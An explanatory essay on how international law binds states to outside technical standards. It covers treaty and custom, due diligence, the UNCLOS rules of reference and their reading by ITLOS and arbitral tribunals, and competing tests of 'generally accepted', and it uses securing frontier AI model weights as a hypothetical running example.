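# How international law incorporates external technical standards into state obligations

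## Why does a technical standard not bind a state by itself?

A technical standard is a detailed specification of how to build, run or protect something. Standards come from UN agencies, such as the International Maritime Organization (IMO) for shipping and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) for air travel, and from bodies outside the UN, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which covers almost every industry. Some of what these bodies produce is law from the start, but much of it is only advice. International law has several ways to make this advice binding on states, and governments use them where safety depends on engineering detail that diplomats cannot sensibly negotiate line by line.

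A technical standard does not bind a state by itself, because technical merit does not make a text international law. Suppose a state hosts a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models. Security specialists have published a good standard for protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, but no treaty the state has joined contains it. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The company follows about half of the standard, and someone steals the weights and uses the model to do damage in another country. The company's failure to follow the whole standard does not by itself mean that the first state broke international law. Even if every expert in the field endorsed the standard, it alone would create no duty for the state.

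### Where a state's duties come from

A national parliament can make a fire code compulsory for people who voted against it. Nothing comparable exists among states. Harrison (2007), in *Evolution of the law of the sea*, starts from the point that no supreme legislature can impose law on a state without its consent. What lawyers have instead is a list. Under Article 38 of its Statute, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, applies treaties, custom and general principles of law, and uses court decisions and scholarly writing as aids in working out what the rules are. On its face the article only instructs one court, but states and commentators treat it, as Harrison says, as something close to an official catalogue of sources. Technical standards do not appear in it. (General principles are broad ideas such as good faith, so they are no place to look for an encryption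 requirement.)

Treaty obligations depend on a state's consent. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, whatever its title. A treaty binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith, but creates no obligation for an outside state unless that state accepts the obligation expressly and in writing. Amendments also require consent. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, an amendment does not bind an existing party that declines to join it, so some parties can remain bound by the old text while others are bound by the new one. This makes it hard to keep a security requirement current by ordinary amendment.

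Custom can bind a state that has not signed any agreement. *Identification of customary international law* (2018), a UN General Assembly resolution, gives the usual test in an annex of conclusions by the International Law Commission (ILC), the UN's expert body for codifying and developing international law. A customary rule needs a general practice that states accept as law. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, though it need not be old. States must also follow it out of a sense of legal right or obligation (*opinio juris*), not merely out of habit.

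The weights standard does poorly on this test. Even if every frontier AI developer adopted it, their conduct would not contribute to custom, because under the ILC's conclusions only the practice of states, and in certain cases of international organisations, does so. Company conduct is at most useful context. If a dozen governments then wrote the standard into their own law, that would be state practice, but they might have done so only to protect valuable technology from spies. Someone would still have to show that they believed international law required it.

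The conclusions do allow custom to exist among a limited number of states, which could matter if only a few host such companies. They also allow a state's silence to count as acceptance if the state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. But a state that objects clearly and persistently while a rule is forming is not bound by it, and a state with a large AI industry to protect might well object.

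A vote by governments in favour of a standard does little to make it binding. A resolution, guideline or code that creates no legal duty by itself is a non-binding instrument, often called soft law. According to the ILC's conclusions, a resolution of an international organisation cannot create a customary rule on its own, but it can be evidence of one or help one to develop. The strength of this evidence depends on the resolution's text and the vote. The Institute of International Law (1987), a private society of scholars, concluded that the UN Charter gives the General Assembly no power to enact rules that bind states in their relations with each other. It also concluded that a resolution declaring existing law and passed without negative votes or abstentions creates a presumption that the law is as declared, which a state may rebut.

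The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, recalling that states' adoption of a 1970 declaration on friendly relations was an indication of what they accepted as customary law. That declaration set out broad legal principles, whereas a guideline on protecting servers is not written as a statement of existing law and would remain a recommendation even if adopted unanimously.

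In shipping, non-binding guidelines on a subject are often followed by a treaty. The IMO adopted guidelines on ballast water, and on the coatings that keep marine growth off hulls, before states negotiated treaties on those topics. Harrison describes such guidelines as giving the industry an idea of what measures to take in the meantime. A state could ignore the guidelines without breaching a treaty, but once the treaties were in force, they bound the states that had accepted them.

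### What the state owes and what the company owes

Even if a technical standard becomes law, the duty to follow it normally falls on the state rather than the company, since treaties and custom work mainly between states. In deep-sea mining, for example, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) allows a private contractor to explore the international seabed only if a state sponsors it, and the sponsor has a "responsibility to ensure" that the contractor follows the rules. *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion of the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), gives the clearest account of how this responsibility ties the state's duty to the contractor's conduct.

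The judges reasoned that treaty rules bind only those who can accept treaties, and that a mining company has its legal basis in domestic law. The rules therefore apply to the company through the state, which must use its power over the company. The company has to comply with the mining rules, and the state has to do enough to secure that compliance. A breach by the company is not automatically a breach by the state. The judges wanted to avoid both making a state liable for every violation by anyone under its jurisdiction and excusing it entirely because private conduct is not its own, since they thought international law rejects both results.

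In practice, the state meets its duty by legislating and supervising. Under UNCLOS, a sponsoring state is not liable for damage its contractor causes if the state has adopted laws, regulations and administrative measures that are reasonably appropriate for securing compliance. The state must also enforce those laws. ITLOS relied here on the ICJ's 2010 judgment in Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay), which required a certain vigilance in enforcing the rules and monitoring public and private operators. Gaps in a state's own law are no excuse, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a state from invoking its internal law to justify failing to perform a treaty.

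For model weights, this would mean something like a statute or licence condition that requires companies to follow the standard, an inspectorate able to check that they do, and action against any company that doesn't. If a determined foreign intelligence service got past these measures, the state might still have met its obligation.

### Due diligence, conduct and result

Due diligence is the degree of care a state must take under international law to prevent harm from activities it can regulate, including private ones. For example, a state that lets a pulp mill open beside a shared river has to monitor the mill as well as write rules for it.

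ITLOS called due diligence a variable concept, meaning that the degree of care it requires can change. Measures that were careful enough at one time may stop being so as scientific or technological knowledge grows, and riskier activities require more care. Prospecting for seabed minerals is generally less risky than exploring a deposit, which is less risky than extracting it, so the state must take more care at each stage. The International Court of Justice applied the same idea to the climate, where it found the standard of care stringent. It added that a careful state's measures take account of "relevant rules and international standards", so a court judging what a state should have done can look to a text that no treaty contains.

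Both courts were dealing with the environment, so applying their reasoning to stolen model weights takes a further argument. That argument could build on the link the International Court of Justice draws between the environmental duty and an older, wider rule from its 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment, that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. The word "knowingly" could matter a lot in a theft case, since a state that never looked at its companies' security might say it knew nothing.

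Due diligence is associated with obligations of conduct, which are duties to make a required effort. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each party sets itself an emissions goal and must pursue domestic measures towards it. The ICJ classed this as an obligation of conduct, meaning that a party must make its best efforts and take measures reasonably capable of achieving the goal, but does not have to guarantee that it will reach it. An obligation of result, by contrast, is a duty to achieve the outcome itself. For example, the 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding numerical emissions targets for a list of states.

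A treaty could protect model weights through an obligation of result or an obligation of conduct. "No weights shall leave the country without permission" would be an obligation of result, and few governments could honestly promise it. "Each party shall require its developers to meet a given standard, and shall enforce that requirement" would be an obligation of conduct. Compliance with the second is also much easier to check from outside, since an inspector can find out whether a state has a law and enforces it, while a successful theft may stay secret for years.

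### Why treaties point to texts that others wrote

The practice of referring to outside rules in a treaty grew out of a safety problem at sea. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho, in *Normative Porosity of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea*, traces it to the International Law Commission's work in the 1950s. Ships had long followed common "rules of the road" to avoid collisions, but as the American lawyer Manley Hudson told the Commission in 1950, these rules were not treaties and states did not have to apply them internationally. Each state could lawfully choose its own rules, which put every ship on the high seas at risk.

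A provision of the 1958 Convention on the High Seas required each state to conform to generally accepted international standards when making safety rules for its ships. Lawyers call such a provision a rule of reference. Harrison notes that the collision rules were in a non-binding instrument at the time, so the provision created a legal obligation to follow them without reproducing their text.

Treaty drafters had practical reasons for relying on external standards. Technical rules are long and detailed, and the people who understand them work in specialised bodies and seldom attend treaty conferences. The rules also change too quickly for custom to keep up, and formal amendment can be nearly as slow. In 1997 the parties to MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, adopted a new annex on air pollution. It could not take effect until enough states had expressly accepted it, which took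 until May 2005, and even then it bound only the states that had accepted it. A computer security rule that took as long would be obsolete by the time it took effect.

A rule of reference can be static, meaning it fixes one version of the outside text, or dynamic, meaning it follows the text as it changes. The seabed mining regulations use a static reference. They oblige sponsoring states to apply the precautionary approach as stated in Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, and ITLOS held that this turned a non-binding statement into a binding obligation. UNCLOS uses dynamic references for shipping, so when a new version of a rule becomes generally accepted, the state's duty changes too, without an amendment to UNCLOS. With a static reference for model weights, a government would know exactly what it was signing, but the standard would become outdated as attackers improved. A dynamic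 reference would stay current, but the government would be promising to follow rules that nobody has written yet.

A technical standard does not bind a state by itself because treaty law and custom require the state's consent to each new rule. Drafters mainly give up this protection when they use rules of reference. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho argues that such rules in UNCLOS bypass separate consent and prevent a state from exempting itself by persistently objecting. He quotes the international lawyer Louis Sohn's reply that a state consents indirectly when it accepts the convention. This is a fair reply, but consent to a category of future rules is weaker than consent to an existing text, and weaker still if the state has no vote in the body that writes the rules. In 2006 Harrison counted seven UNCLOS parties that were not members of the IMO, five of them landlocked. Non-members may attend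 IMO meetings, but generally only as observers. Drafters also lose some certainty, because states can disagree about which standards a phrase like "generally accepted" covers.

Pointing a treaty at an outside text is only one of the ways in which a standard can come to shape what a state must do. The main routes are:

- reference clauses in treaties
- delegated rule-making, in which states empower an organisation to write and amend rules
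- judicial use of a standard to measure a state's care
- trade law

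## How do the law of the sea's rules of reference work?

UNCLOS, the main treaty on the use of the oceans, had 168 states and the European Union as parties by 2024. It contains almost no engineering detail, such as how thick a tanker's hull must be or which lights a ship must show at night. For such matters the drafters relied on rules of reference, whose wording varies by article. Some of these clauses require a state to match an outside text, some require it only to consider the text, and a few forbid it to impose stricter requirements than the text contains. ITLOS (2024), in an advisory opinion on climate change, observed that the clauses differ in scope and legal effect.

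### Flag, coastal and port states

A state's duties under these clauses depend on its connection to the ship. Suppose a tanker registered in Panama sails past Spain to unload in the Netherlands. Panama is the flag state, Spain is a coastal state and the Netherlands is the port state.

Flag states' duties fall most heavily on Panama. Article 94, as reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* (2015), requires a flag state to keep a register of its ships, exercise jurisdiction over each ship's master and crew, and take the measures necessary for safety at sea. Those measures cover construction, equipment, training and the prevention of collisions. A qualified surveyor must examine each ship before registration and at intervals afterwards.

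Spain's powers shrink with distance from the shore. It is sovereign in its territorial sea, which can extend 12 nautical miles. The tanker still has a right of innocent passage there, which lets it sail through without stopping as long as it does nothing to harm Spain's peace, good order or security. In the exclusive economic zone (EEZ), which lies beyond the territorial sea and extends out to 200 nautical miles, Spain controls fishing and seabed resources and has some jurisdiction over pollution, but foreign ships keep their freedom of navigation. The Netherlands has more freedom than Spain to regulate the tanker, because the tanker enters a Dutch port by choice and the Dutch government can attach conditions to entry.

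A flag state may be thousands of miles from its ships and may not police them well, which is a reason to give coastal and port states some power over them. But if every coastal state could write its own rules on how to build a ship, a tanker that was legal off one country's coast might be illegal off the next. Referring all these states to the same outside rules eases both problems.

### Verb, description and body

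In a reference clause, the verb sets how closely the state must follow the outside texts, and a description identifies which texts count. Most clauses also name the kind of body that makes those texts.

"Take into account" is the weakest of the verbs. "Conform to", in Article 94(5), is much stronger. A flag state must bring its safety measures into line with the outside regulations and take any steps necessary to make its ships observe them. Article 211(2) requires a flag state's pollution laws to "at least have the same effect as" the outside rules, so the state can choose its own wording and legal form as long as the result is no weaker. The articles on offshore drilling, deep-sea mining and dumping use "no less effective than", which means much the same.

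The phrase "give effect to", by contrast, sets a condition on coastal states' power to legislate. A coastal state may make certain laws for foreign ships only if those laws put the outside rules into practice.

The descriptions also vary, and ITLOS gave each of the main ones a meaning:

- "Internationally agreed" rules, standards and recommended practices are the widest class, and include non-binding texts.
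- "Generally accepted" international rules and standards (GAIRS) may be those in legal instruments that a sufficiently large number of states accept. How many is enough is a separate problem.
- "Applicable" rules are those that already bind the state concerned, by treaty or custom.

A reference to "generally accepted" rules can therefore bind a state to an outside standard it never individually accepted. A reference to "applicable" rules cannot, and mostly adds a duty to implement and enforce what the state already owes.

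The articles differ in how they identify the body whose rules count. Article 211 refers to "the competent international organization", in the singular, which ITLOS understood to mean the IMO. Articles 207 and 212 use the plural, "competent international organizations". ITLOS read the same plural in Article 197, on cooperation, to cover every organisation competent to deal directly or indirectly with the problem at hand. Articles 21(2) and 94(5) name no body, so on their wording a rule from outside the IMO could qualify.

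The drafters sometimes tied a strict obligation to a broad range of international norms. Article 208(3) requires a coastal state's laws on pollution from offshore drilling to be no less effective than international rules, standards "and recommended practices and procedures". On that wording, even a practice that is only recommended can become a legal minimum.

Article 60, on oil platforms and other structures in the EEZ, shows how much the wording can vary within a single article. Under the text on InforMEA, a UN portal for environmental treaties, a coastal state that removes a disused platform must take generally accepted standards into account, while ships near a working platform must comply with such standards. The safety zone around a platform may extend no more than 500 metres unless generally accepted standards authorise a wider one or the competent organisation recommends it, so a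 recommendation alone can enlarge a state's legal powers.

The table sets out the main clauses.

| Article | Who and where | Duty or limit | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21(2) | Coastal state, territorial sea | May regulate the design, construction, manning or equipment of foreign ships only by giving effect to generally accepted rules or standards | Ceiling |
| 60(3), (5), (6) | Coastal state and passing ships, EEZ | State takes standards into account when removing platforms and setting safety zones; ships comply with standards on navigating near them | Mixed |
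| 94(3)–(5) | Flag state | Takes safety measures that conform to generally accepted regulations, procedures and practices, and secures their observance | Match |
| 207(1) | Every state, pollution from land | Legislates, taking internationally agreed rules, standards and recommended practices into account | Consideration |
| 210(6) | Every state, dumping | Has laws no less effective than the global rules and standards | Floor |
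| 211(2) | Flag state, pollution from ships | Has laws with at least the same effect as GAIRS | Floor |
| 211(5) | Coastal state, EEZ | May adopt laws on pollution from foreign ships that conform to and give effect to GAIRS | Ceiling |
| 212(1) | Every state, pollution through the air | Legislates, taking internationally agreed rules, standards and recommended practices into account | Consideration |
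| 217(1) | Flag state | Ensures that its ships comply with applicable international rules and with its own pollution laws | Enforcement |

### Floors and ceilings

A reference can set the least that a state must do or the most that it may do. Suppose a generally accepted rule, designed to prevent oil spills, required tanker hulls to be at least 15 millimetres thick. Article 211(2) would oblige Panama to require at least 15 millimetres for its own tankers, but Panama could choose to require 18. Spain could require 15 millimetres for foreign tankers passing through its territorial sea, but Article 21(2) would prevent it from requiring more.

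The ceiling keeps coastal states from imposing different design requirements on the same ship, which can't change its hull at each boundary as it can its behaviour. This is also why Article 21(2) covers only design, construction, manning and equipment. Within its territorial sea, a coastal state can still make its own rules on what ships discharge, as long as it doesn't hamper innocent passage. The ceiling is broader in the EEZ. Under Article 211(5), in the United Nations' *Protection and Preservation of the Marine Environment* (Part XII of UNCLOS), a coastal state's laws on pollution from foreign ships must conform to GAIRS, including its laws on discharges.

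A ceiling clause also benefits the coastal state. Neither Article 21(2) nor Article 211(5) makes the coastal state's power depend on whether the ship's flag state has accepted the rule. On their plain wording, once a standard is generally accepted, coastal states can apply it even to ships whose flag state has not joined the underlying treaty.

There are two exceptions to the ceiling. First, if the international rules are inadequate for a particular part of its EEZ, a coastal state can send the IMO scientific and technical evidence and ask for special measures. The IMO has 12 months to decide whether conditions in the area justify them, and the resulting laws cannot apply to foreign ships until 15 months after the request. The state may add rules only on discharges or navigation, and may not set design standards stricter than GAIRS. Second, Article 234 allows coastal states to adopt their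 own non-discriminatory pollution rules for ships in waters covered by ice for most of the year. They must have due regard to navigation and to the best available scientific evidence, but the article does not mention GAIRS.

Ports are the largest gap in the rules of reference. Article 211(3) assumes that states will set their own pollution requirements as conditions of entry, and obliges them only to publicise these requirements and notify the IMO. In the example, the Netherlands could refuse entry to tankers with hulls thinner than 18 millimetres, though it could not discriminate against any particular state's ships. A country with busy ports can therefore press shipowners to exceed the international standard without changing it.

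### Who enforces the outside rule

Enforcement begins with the flag state. Article 217 requires it to keep ships in port if they do not meet international requirements, to inspect its ships periodically, and to ensure that they carry the required certificates. It must investigate violations by its ships wherever they happen, and its penalties must be severe enough to discourage them. Other states must accept its certificates unless there are clear grounds to believe the ship's condition does not match them.

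A port state may investigate and prosecute a ship that is voluntarily in its port for a discharge on the high seas that broke applicable international rules. This power is unusual, but a shared standard makes it easier to accept because the port state is not imposing its own rules on conduct outside its waters.

A coastal state's powers in its exclusive economic zone (EEZ) increase with the harm. If the state has clear grounds to believe that a passing ship has broken the international pollution rules, it may ask for the ship's identity and its last and next ports of call. It may board and inspect the ship if the violation caused a substantial discharge that threatens significant pollution and the ship refuses to answer or gives plainly false answers. It may detain the ship only with clear objective evidence of a discharge that causes or threatens major damage.

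A flag state can often make another state suspend its prosecution of a ship for a violation outside that state's territorial sea by bringing its own charges within six months. It cannot do so if the coastal state has suffered major damage, or if the flag state has repeatedly disregarded its duty to enforce the international rules. So a flag state that keeps ignoring the external standard breaches the treaty and also risks losing control over cases against its ships.

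### How ITLOS read the clauses in 2024

For decades, most discussion of these clauses came from scholars. ITLOS interpreted them in May 2024, after a commission of small island states asked it what UNCLOS requires its parties to do about climate change.

ITLOS first had to decide whether greenhouse gases are marine pollution. UNCLOS defines pollution as substances or energy that people introduce into the sea, directly or indirectly, and that cause harm or are likely to. Carbon dioxide dissolves in seawater, and the ocean absorbs most of the heat that greenhouse gases trap, so ITLOS concluded that emissions fit the definition. Which reference clauses apply depends on the source of the gas. Articles 207 and 212 cover emissions from a power station, while Article 211 covers emissions from a ship's engine. A state's duties therefore differ between the two sources, even though a tonne of carbon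 dioxide from either has the same effect on the sea.

For the power station, the state must pass laws "taking into account" internationally agreed rules, standards and recommended practices. ITLOS held that the state must give these due consideration in good faith but need not adopt them in its national law. The judges found that they include the UN's 1992 framework convention on climate change and the Paris Agreement. For pollution through the air, they also include the carbon offsetting scheme for airlines in an annex to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation.

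The duty to "take into account" international texts is real but light. A government would fail it by writing its emissions law without looking at those texts, but would probably meet it by studying a non-binding guideline and then departing from it for stated reasons. ITLOS gave no test for telling honest consideration from pretense. The judges added that a state must in any case comply with the agreed rules that bind it, so "taking into account" does not weaken an existing treaty obligation.

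For pollution from ships, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) read Article 211(2) as setting a minimum. A flag state's laws must have at least the same effect as generally accepted international rules and standards (GAIRS) and may be stricter. The judges expressly contrasted this with the duty to take rules into account. They noted that the IMO had amended the air pollution annex of MARPOL in 2011 and 2021 to cut greenhouse gas emissions from ships, but made no finding that those amendments are generally accepted.

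Articles 213 and 222 deal with enforcement on land and in the air. Both require states to implement "applicable" international rules, which ITLOS read narrowly to mean rules already binding on the state. Even so, ITLOS held that if a state is bound by rules in a climate treaty and takes no measures to implement them, it is also responsible for a breach of UNCLOS, which has compulsory dispute settlement.

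ITLOS read "applicable" the same way in Article 217, which covers enforcement by flag states. A flag state that is not party to MARPOL must still enforce equivalent standards, because Article 217 also obliges it to enforce its own pollution laws, and Article 211(2) requires those laws to match GAIRS. The judges did not address what "applicable" means when a port or coastal state acts against a foreign ship. The term could mean binding on the enforcing state, the flag state, or both.

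An advisory opinion does not bind states as a judgment binds the parties to a case, but by Cavalcanti de Mello Filho's count, 11 of the 34 states that filed written statements supported the reading that Articles 207 and 212 refer states to the climate treaties. India warned that interpretation might expand obligations beyond what the parties had consented to.

Rioseco (2025), in *The ITLOS Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and International Law*, argues that ITLOS did not adequately explain how outside materials fitted into its reasoning, and that it set no criteria for deciding when an outside rule is compatible with UNCLOS. ITLOS relied on rules of reference, on an article about UNCLOS's relationship with other environmental treaties, and on the general principle that a treaty should be read together with other relevant law. Rioseco's complaints are fair, but they count most against the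 general principle, which leaves judges to decide which outside law is relevant. With a rule of reference, the parties agreed to a text that refers to outside materials. India's worry about consent is also weaker for rules of reference, at least where the clause only requires states to consider those materials.

### Collision rules in the South China Sea

*The South China Sea Arbitration* (2016), which the Philippines brought against China, is the clearest decided example of a reference clause turning a breach of technical rules into a breach of UNCLOS. The tribunal did this by applying Article 94. According to the case record of the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which served as the tribunal's registry, China rejected the arbitration from the start and appointed no one to represent it. The five arbitrators proceeded anyway and issued their final award in July 2016.

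In April and May 2012, Chinese law enforcement ships tried to stop Philippine vessels from reaching Scarborough Shoal, a reef that both countries claim. The Chinese ships repeatedly approached at high speed and tried to cross close in front of the Philippine vessels. The press release on the award, also titled *The South China Sea Arbitration* (2016), records the finding that the Chinese ships unlawfully created a serious risk of collision by physically obstructing the Philippine vessels.

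The arbitrators relied on the reference clause in Article 94 to find that dangerous seamanship breached UNCLOS. The article requires a flag state to take measures to prevent collisions, and those measures must conform to generally accepted international regulations. These include the 1972 collision regulations, a detailed code on matters such as safe speed and which ship gives way. The arbitrators held that Article 94 incorporates the regulations into UNCLOS, so that violating them violates UNCLOS. They found that the Chinese ships had broken several of the rules, including those on safe speed and giving way, and that China had therefore breached Article 94.

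The clause also mattered for the tribunal's jurisdiction. As Cavalcanti de Mello Filho explains, a tribunal of this type can hear only disputes about the interpretation or application of UNCLOS, so the arbitrators could not have decided a claim based on the collision regulations alone. Because Article 94 brought the regulations into UNCLOS, the arbitrators could examine how the ships were handled, rule by rule. A reference clause can therefore allow a court to hear disputes about an outside standard when no court could otherwise do so.

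The award is strong authority that a breach of a referenced standard is a breach of the treaty, but the facts were easy in two respects. China had joined the treaty containing the collision regulations, so the arbitrators did not have to apply them to a state that had not joined that treaty. The ships also belonged to the Chinese government. With a privately owned ship, a claimant would have to show that the flag state had failed in its own duty to regulate and supervise. Article 236 exempts government ships on non-commercial service from UNCLOS's environmental provisions, so government ownership would have been a defence under the pollution clauses. The exemption does not extend to Article 94, which is in a different part of the treaty.

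Other attempts to use the clauses have produced less. Ireland invoked Articles 207, 212 and 213 against the United Kingdom over the MOX nuclear fuel plant, but withdrew the claim in 2007. In 2024 Luxembourg went to ITLOS over Mexico's detention of the *Zheng He*, a Luxembourg-flagged ship. It argued that the detention prevented it from carrying out its duties under Article 94(5), and that the generally accepted regulations in that article include both the main IMO treaty on safety at sea and the Maritime Labour Convention. The Maritime Labour Convention is an International Labour Organization treaty, so the argument depended on Article 94(5) covering more than the IMO's rules. ITLOS noted the argument in its order of July 2024 but did not address it.

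### The IMO's own position

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) has an interest in how broadly courts read these clauses, since they can extend its rules to states that have not accepted them one by one. In a written statement for the climate case, the IMO (2023) argued that UNCLOS parties must give full effect to generally accepted rules and standards, through national legislation and through enforcement within their jurisdiction. Like Sohn, it reasoned that states agreed to this system when they joined UNCLOS. The treaty sets the general duty, and the competent organisations add specific obligations as new problems arise.

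In its statement, the IMO was firm about the duty but much more cautious about which texts it covers. It said that the specific obligations are contained in treaties, regulations, resolutions and other instruments, and that they may "arguably" count as generally accepted. It also acknowledged that no specific criteria determine when or how a rule reaches that status. Instead, it pointed to the participation in its work of 175 member states and nearly every organisation with an interest in regulating shipping.

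This leaves open what counts as acceptance. If taking part in the IMO's work is enough, even a non-binding resolution might become a minimum for every flag state, but far fewer texts qualify if states must have joined the instrument containing the rule. ITLOS's description of GAIRS is closer to the narrower view because it emphasizes legal instruments that enough states accept, though the judges said only that the term "may" refer to such rules.

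UNCLOS and the IMO also have different members. In June 2023 the IMO listed ten UNCLOS parties that were not IMO members, up from Harrison's count of seven in 2006, though one of the ten, Niue, had joined the most important IMO treaties. It also listed 17 IMO members that were not parties to UNCLOS, including the United States, Türkiye and Iran. These 17 states help write IMO standards, but UNCLOS's reference clauses do not bind them as treaty law. An IMO standard binds them through the IMO treaties they join or through customary international law.

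## When does a standard count as generally accepted?

UNCLOS uses the phrase "generally accepted" in more than a dozen provisions but never defines it. Harrison recounts that in May 1980, before the treaty was finished, the IMO wrote to the chair of the conference's drafting committee to ask whether a rule became generally accepted once states had endorsed it in a suitable forum, such as through adoption by an international body, or whether it had to be in a treaty already in force. The 1982 text contains no answer. A committee of the International Law Association (ILA), a private society of international lawyers, later concluded that the drafters had kept the phrase vague on purpose to preserve the compromise behind it.

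Lawyers have proposed four main tests for whether a standard is generally accepted: it is already customary law, it is in a treaty in force, states widely follow it, or the competent organisation has adopted it. A flag state's minimum duties and a coastal state's maximum powers both depend on which test is right.

### Custom

The strictest test comes from *Rules of Reference in the new Convention* (van Reenen, 1981), written while states were still negotiating UNCLOS. Van Reenen borrowed the criteria that the International Court of Justice used in its 1969 *North Sea Continental Shelf* judgment to decide when a treaty rule has become custom: widespread and representative participation in the treaty, and extensive and virtually uniform state practice. On this view, a state can show acceptance without ratifying anything, for instance by helping to create a rule or by not protesting when other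 states create one, so even a recommendation can develop into custom.

This test leaves the clause with almost no effect. Custom already binds every state except a persistent objector, so a duty to follow generally accepted standards would only repeat an existing duty. The Finnish scholar Kari Hakapää made this objection in 1981. Harrison suggests, as a partial defence, that the clause might confirm that certain standards have become custom while recognising that they can change. That is still a limited effect for a clause that sets the minimum for every flag state's pollution laws.

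Drafting history found by van Reenen also counts against the custom test. The chairman of the conference's English language group proposed that "generally accepted" should describe rules binding on UNCLOS parties "whether or not they are otherwise binding". This is weak evidence on its own, because it was the only clear statement to that effect in the conference reports, but it is consistent with the clause's origin in collision rules that states did not yet have to follow.

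### A treaty in force

Under the second test, a standard is generally accepted once the treaty containing it has entered into force. The maritime lawyer Mario Valenzuela argued that IMO treaties in force necessarily have general acceptance, because they take effect only when enough states, with enough of the world's shipping, have joined. A court would find this test easy to apply, since a treaty enters into force on a specific date.

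But the thresholds for entry into force vary a lot. According to Harrison, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) needed 25 states with 50% of world tonnage, and MARPOL needed 15 states with 50%. The treaty on ballast water needed 30 states with 35%, and the one on hull coatings only 25 states with 25%. If entry into force were enough, states with a quarter of the world's shipping could set hull-coating rules for the rest. The Greek lawyer Gregorios Timagenis objected that small minorities could impose their wishes in this way.

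Some governments preferred a much narrower meaning. Walker and Noyes (2002) report in *Definitions for the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention* that states negotiating a ship registration treaty, concluded in 1986, took "generally accepted" to mean the norms a state had itself accepted by ratifying treaties. This reading fully protects state consent, but it gives "generally accepted" the same meaning that ITLOS gave "applicable" in 2024.

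A more plausible version requires a treaty that is in force and widely ratified. ITLOS leaned toward this version in 2024 when it referred to widely accepted legal instruments, but it did not say how many states are enough.

### Counting states and ships

Shipping lawyers measure acceptance by how many states are party to a treaty and by those states' share of the world merchant fleet, in gross tonnage (a measure of a ship's internal volume). A ship counts towards the state where it is registered, so a state with a large register adds far more to this share than one with no ships.

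The main IMO treaties have many parties and cover nearly all world tonnage. In a lecture printed in the IMO International Maritime Law Institute's *Mr. Koji Sekimizu (Secretary-General of IMO) Visits ITLOS* (2014), Sekimizu reported that SOLAS had 162 parties, MARPOL 152, and STCW, the treaty on the training and certification of seafarers, 157. Each covered about 99% of world tonnage. By December 2025 MARPOL had 162 parties and covered 98.89% of tonnage, according to the Wikipedia entry *International Maritime Organization*. The ten additional states barely changed its share because nearly all the states with large ship registers had already joined. *Promoting Maritime Treaty Ratification* (2025), from the International Chamber of Shipping, a shipowners' association, similarly describes governments as implementing all three treaties across virtually the whole merchant fleet.

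No one seriously doubts that treaties at this level are generally accepted. The harder cases are in the middle, and MARPOL has contained several of them. A state that joins it must accept the first two annexes but can decline others. Harrison gives the IMO's figures for January 2005:

| MARPOL annex | Subject | Share of world tonnage |
|---|---|---|
| I and II (compulsory) | Oil; harmful liquids in bulk | 97% |
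| III | Harmful substances in packages | 92.99% |
| IV | Sewage | 54.35% |
| V | Garbage | 95.23% |
| VI | Air pollution | 60.04% |

Annexes III and V look generally accepted on these numbers. Annex IV covered only just over half the world's shipping, and it would be odd to call a rule generally accepted when nearly half was outside it. No court has said what share between those figures is enough. But the International Court of Justice warned in 1969 against lightly presuming that a state has become bound by an instrument it never formally accepted, which is a reason to set the threshold high.

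### Wide practice, and the ILA committee

The third test is what states do, whatever the legal form of the text. Budislav Vukas, a member of Yugoslavia's delegation to the conference, discussed it in a chapter of Soons's *Implementation of The Law of the Sea Convention Through International Institutions* (1990). Harrison quotes the chapter's conclusion, in which Vukas thought it plausible, given the drafters' intent, to require less than custom does. The International Law Commission had taken a similar view in 1956, when it said that the forerunner of today's clause covered products of international cooperation that no formal treaty had confirmed.

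The ILA's committee on coastal state jurisdiction over marine pollution gave the state practice test its fullest support. It worked from 1993 to 2000 and sent its members questionnaires about what their states did. Walker and Noyes describe its first report, of 1996, as rejecting three other readings of "generally accepted": custom, whatever a state has ratified, and any IMO treaty in force. The committee deliberately made its test differ from custom in two ways: practice does not need time to mature, and a state cannot exempt itself by persistently objecting.

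*The Work of the International Law Association's Committee on Coastal State Jurisdiction* (Franckx, 2000) is the rapporteur's summary of the committee's final report. The committee concluded that UNCLOS parties are bound by generally accepted technical rules "in whatever form they are expressed", so a code or resolution can qualify. Much like Sohn, it reasoned that a state consents to this technique of law-making when it joins UNCLOS.

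The committee became more cautious about states outside UNCLOS. In its second report, it suggested that the duty to follow generally accepted rules was itself customary law, which would bind all states. In its final report, it said only that states accept the technique of incorporating outside rules by reference when they become parties to UNCLOS. Franckx firmly believed that the duty was not customary law, because the conference had only recently extended it from safety to pollution and some lawyers disputed the technique even among UNCLOS parties. For example, Franckx argued that as long as Türkiye stayed out of UNCLOS, other states should not hold its ships to these standards merely because they were generally accepted.

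The practice test gives the clause real effect and explains why non-binding collision rules could fall within it. Its weakness is that lawyers disagree about what counts as evidence of practice. Bernard Oxman, an American specialist in the law of the sea, looked to enforcement and gave little weight to what governments say at conferences. Otherwise, Oxman argued, international organisations would gain a power to legislate that nobody meant to give them. Harrison replies that negotiating and adopting a standard is also state practice, and that states have ample chance to object during the process.

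Harrison also cites two UN General Assembly resolutions. A 2005 resolution called on all states to implement the IMO's code on ship and port security, whether or not they had joined the underlying treaty. A 2006 resolution only encouraged states to join MARPOL's Annex VI. The difference in wording suggests that governments saw the security code as a general standard and Annex VI as still optional. This evidence is weak, though, because a government can vote for a resolution and then do nothing to implement it at home.

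### Adoption by the competent organisation

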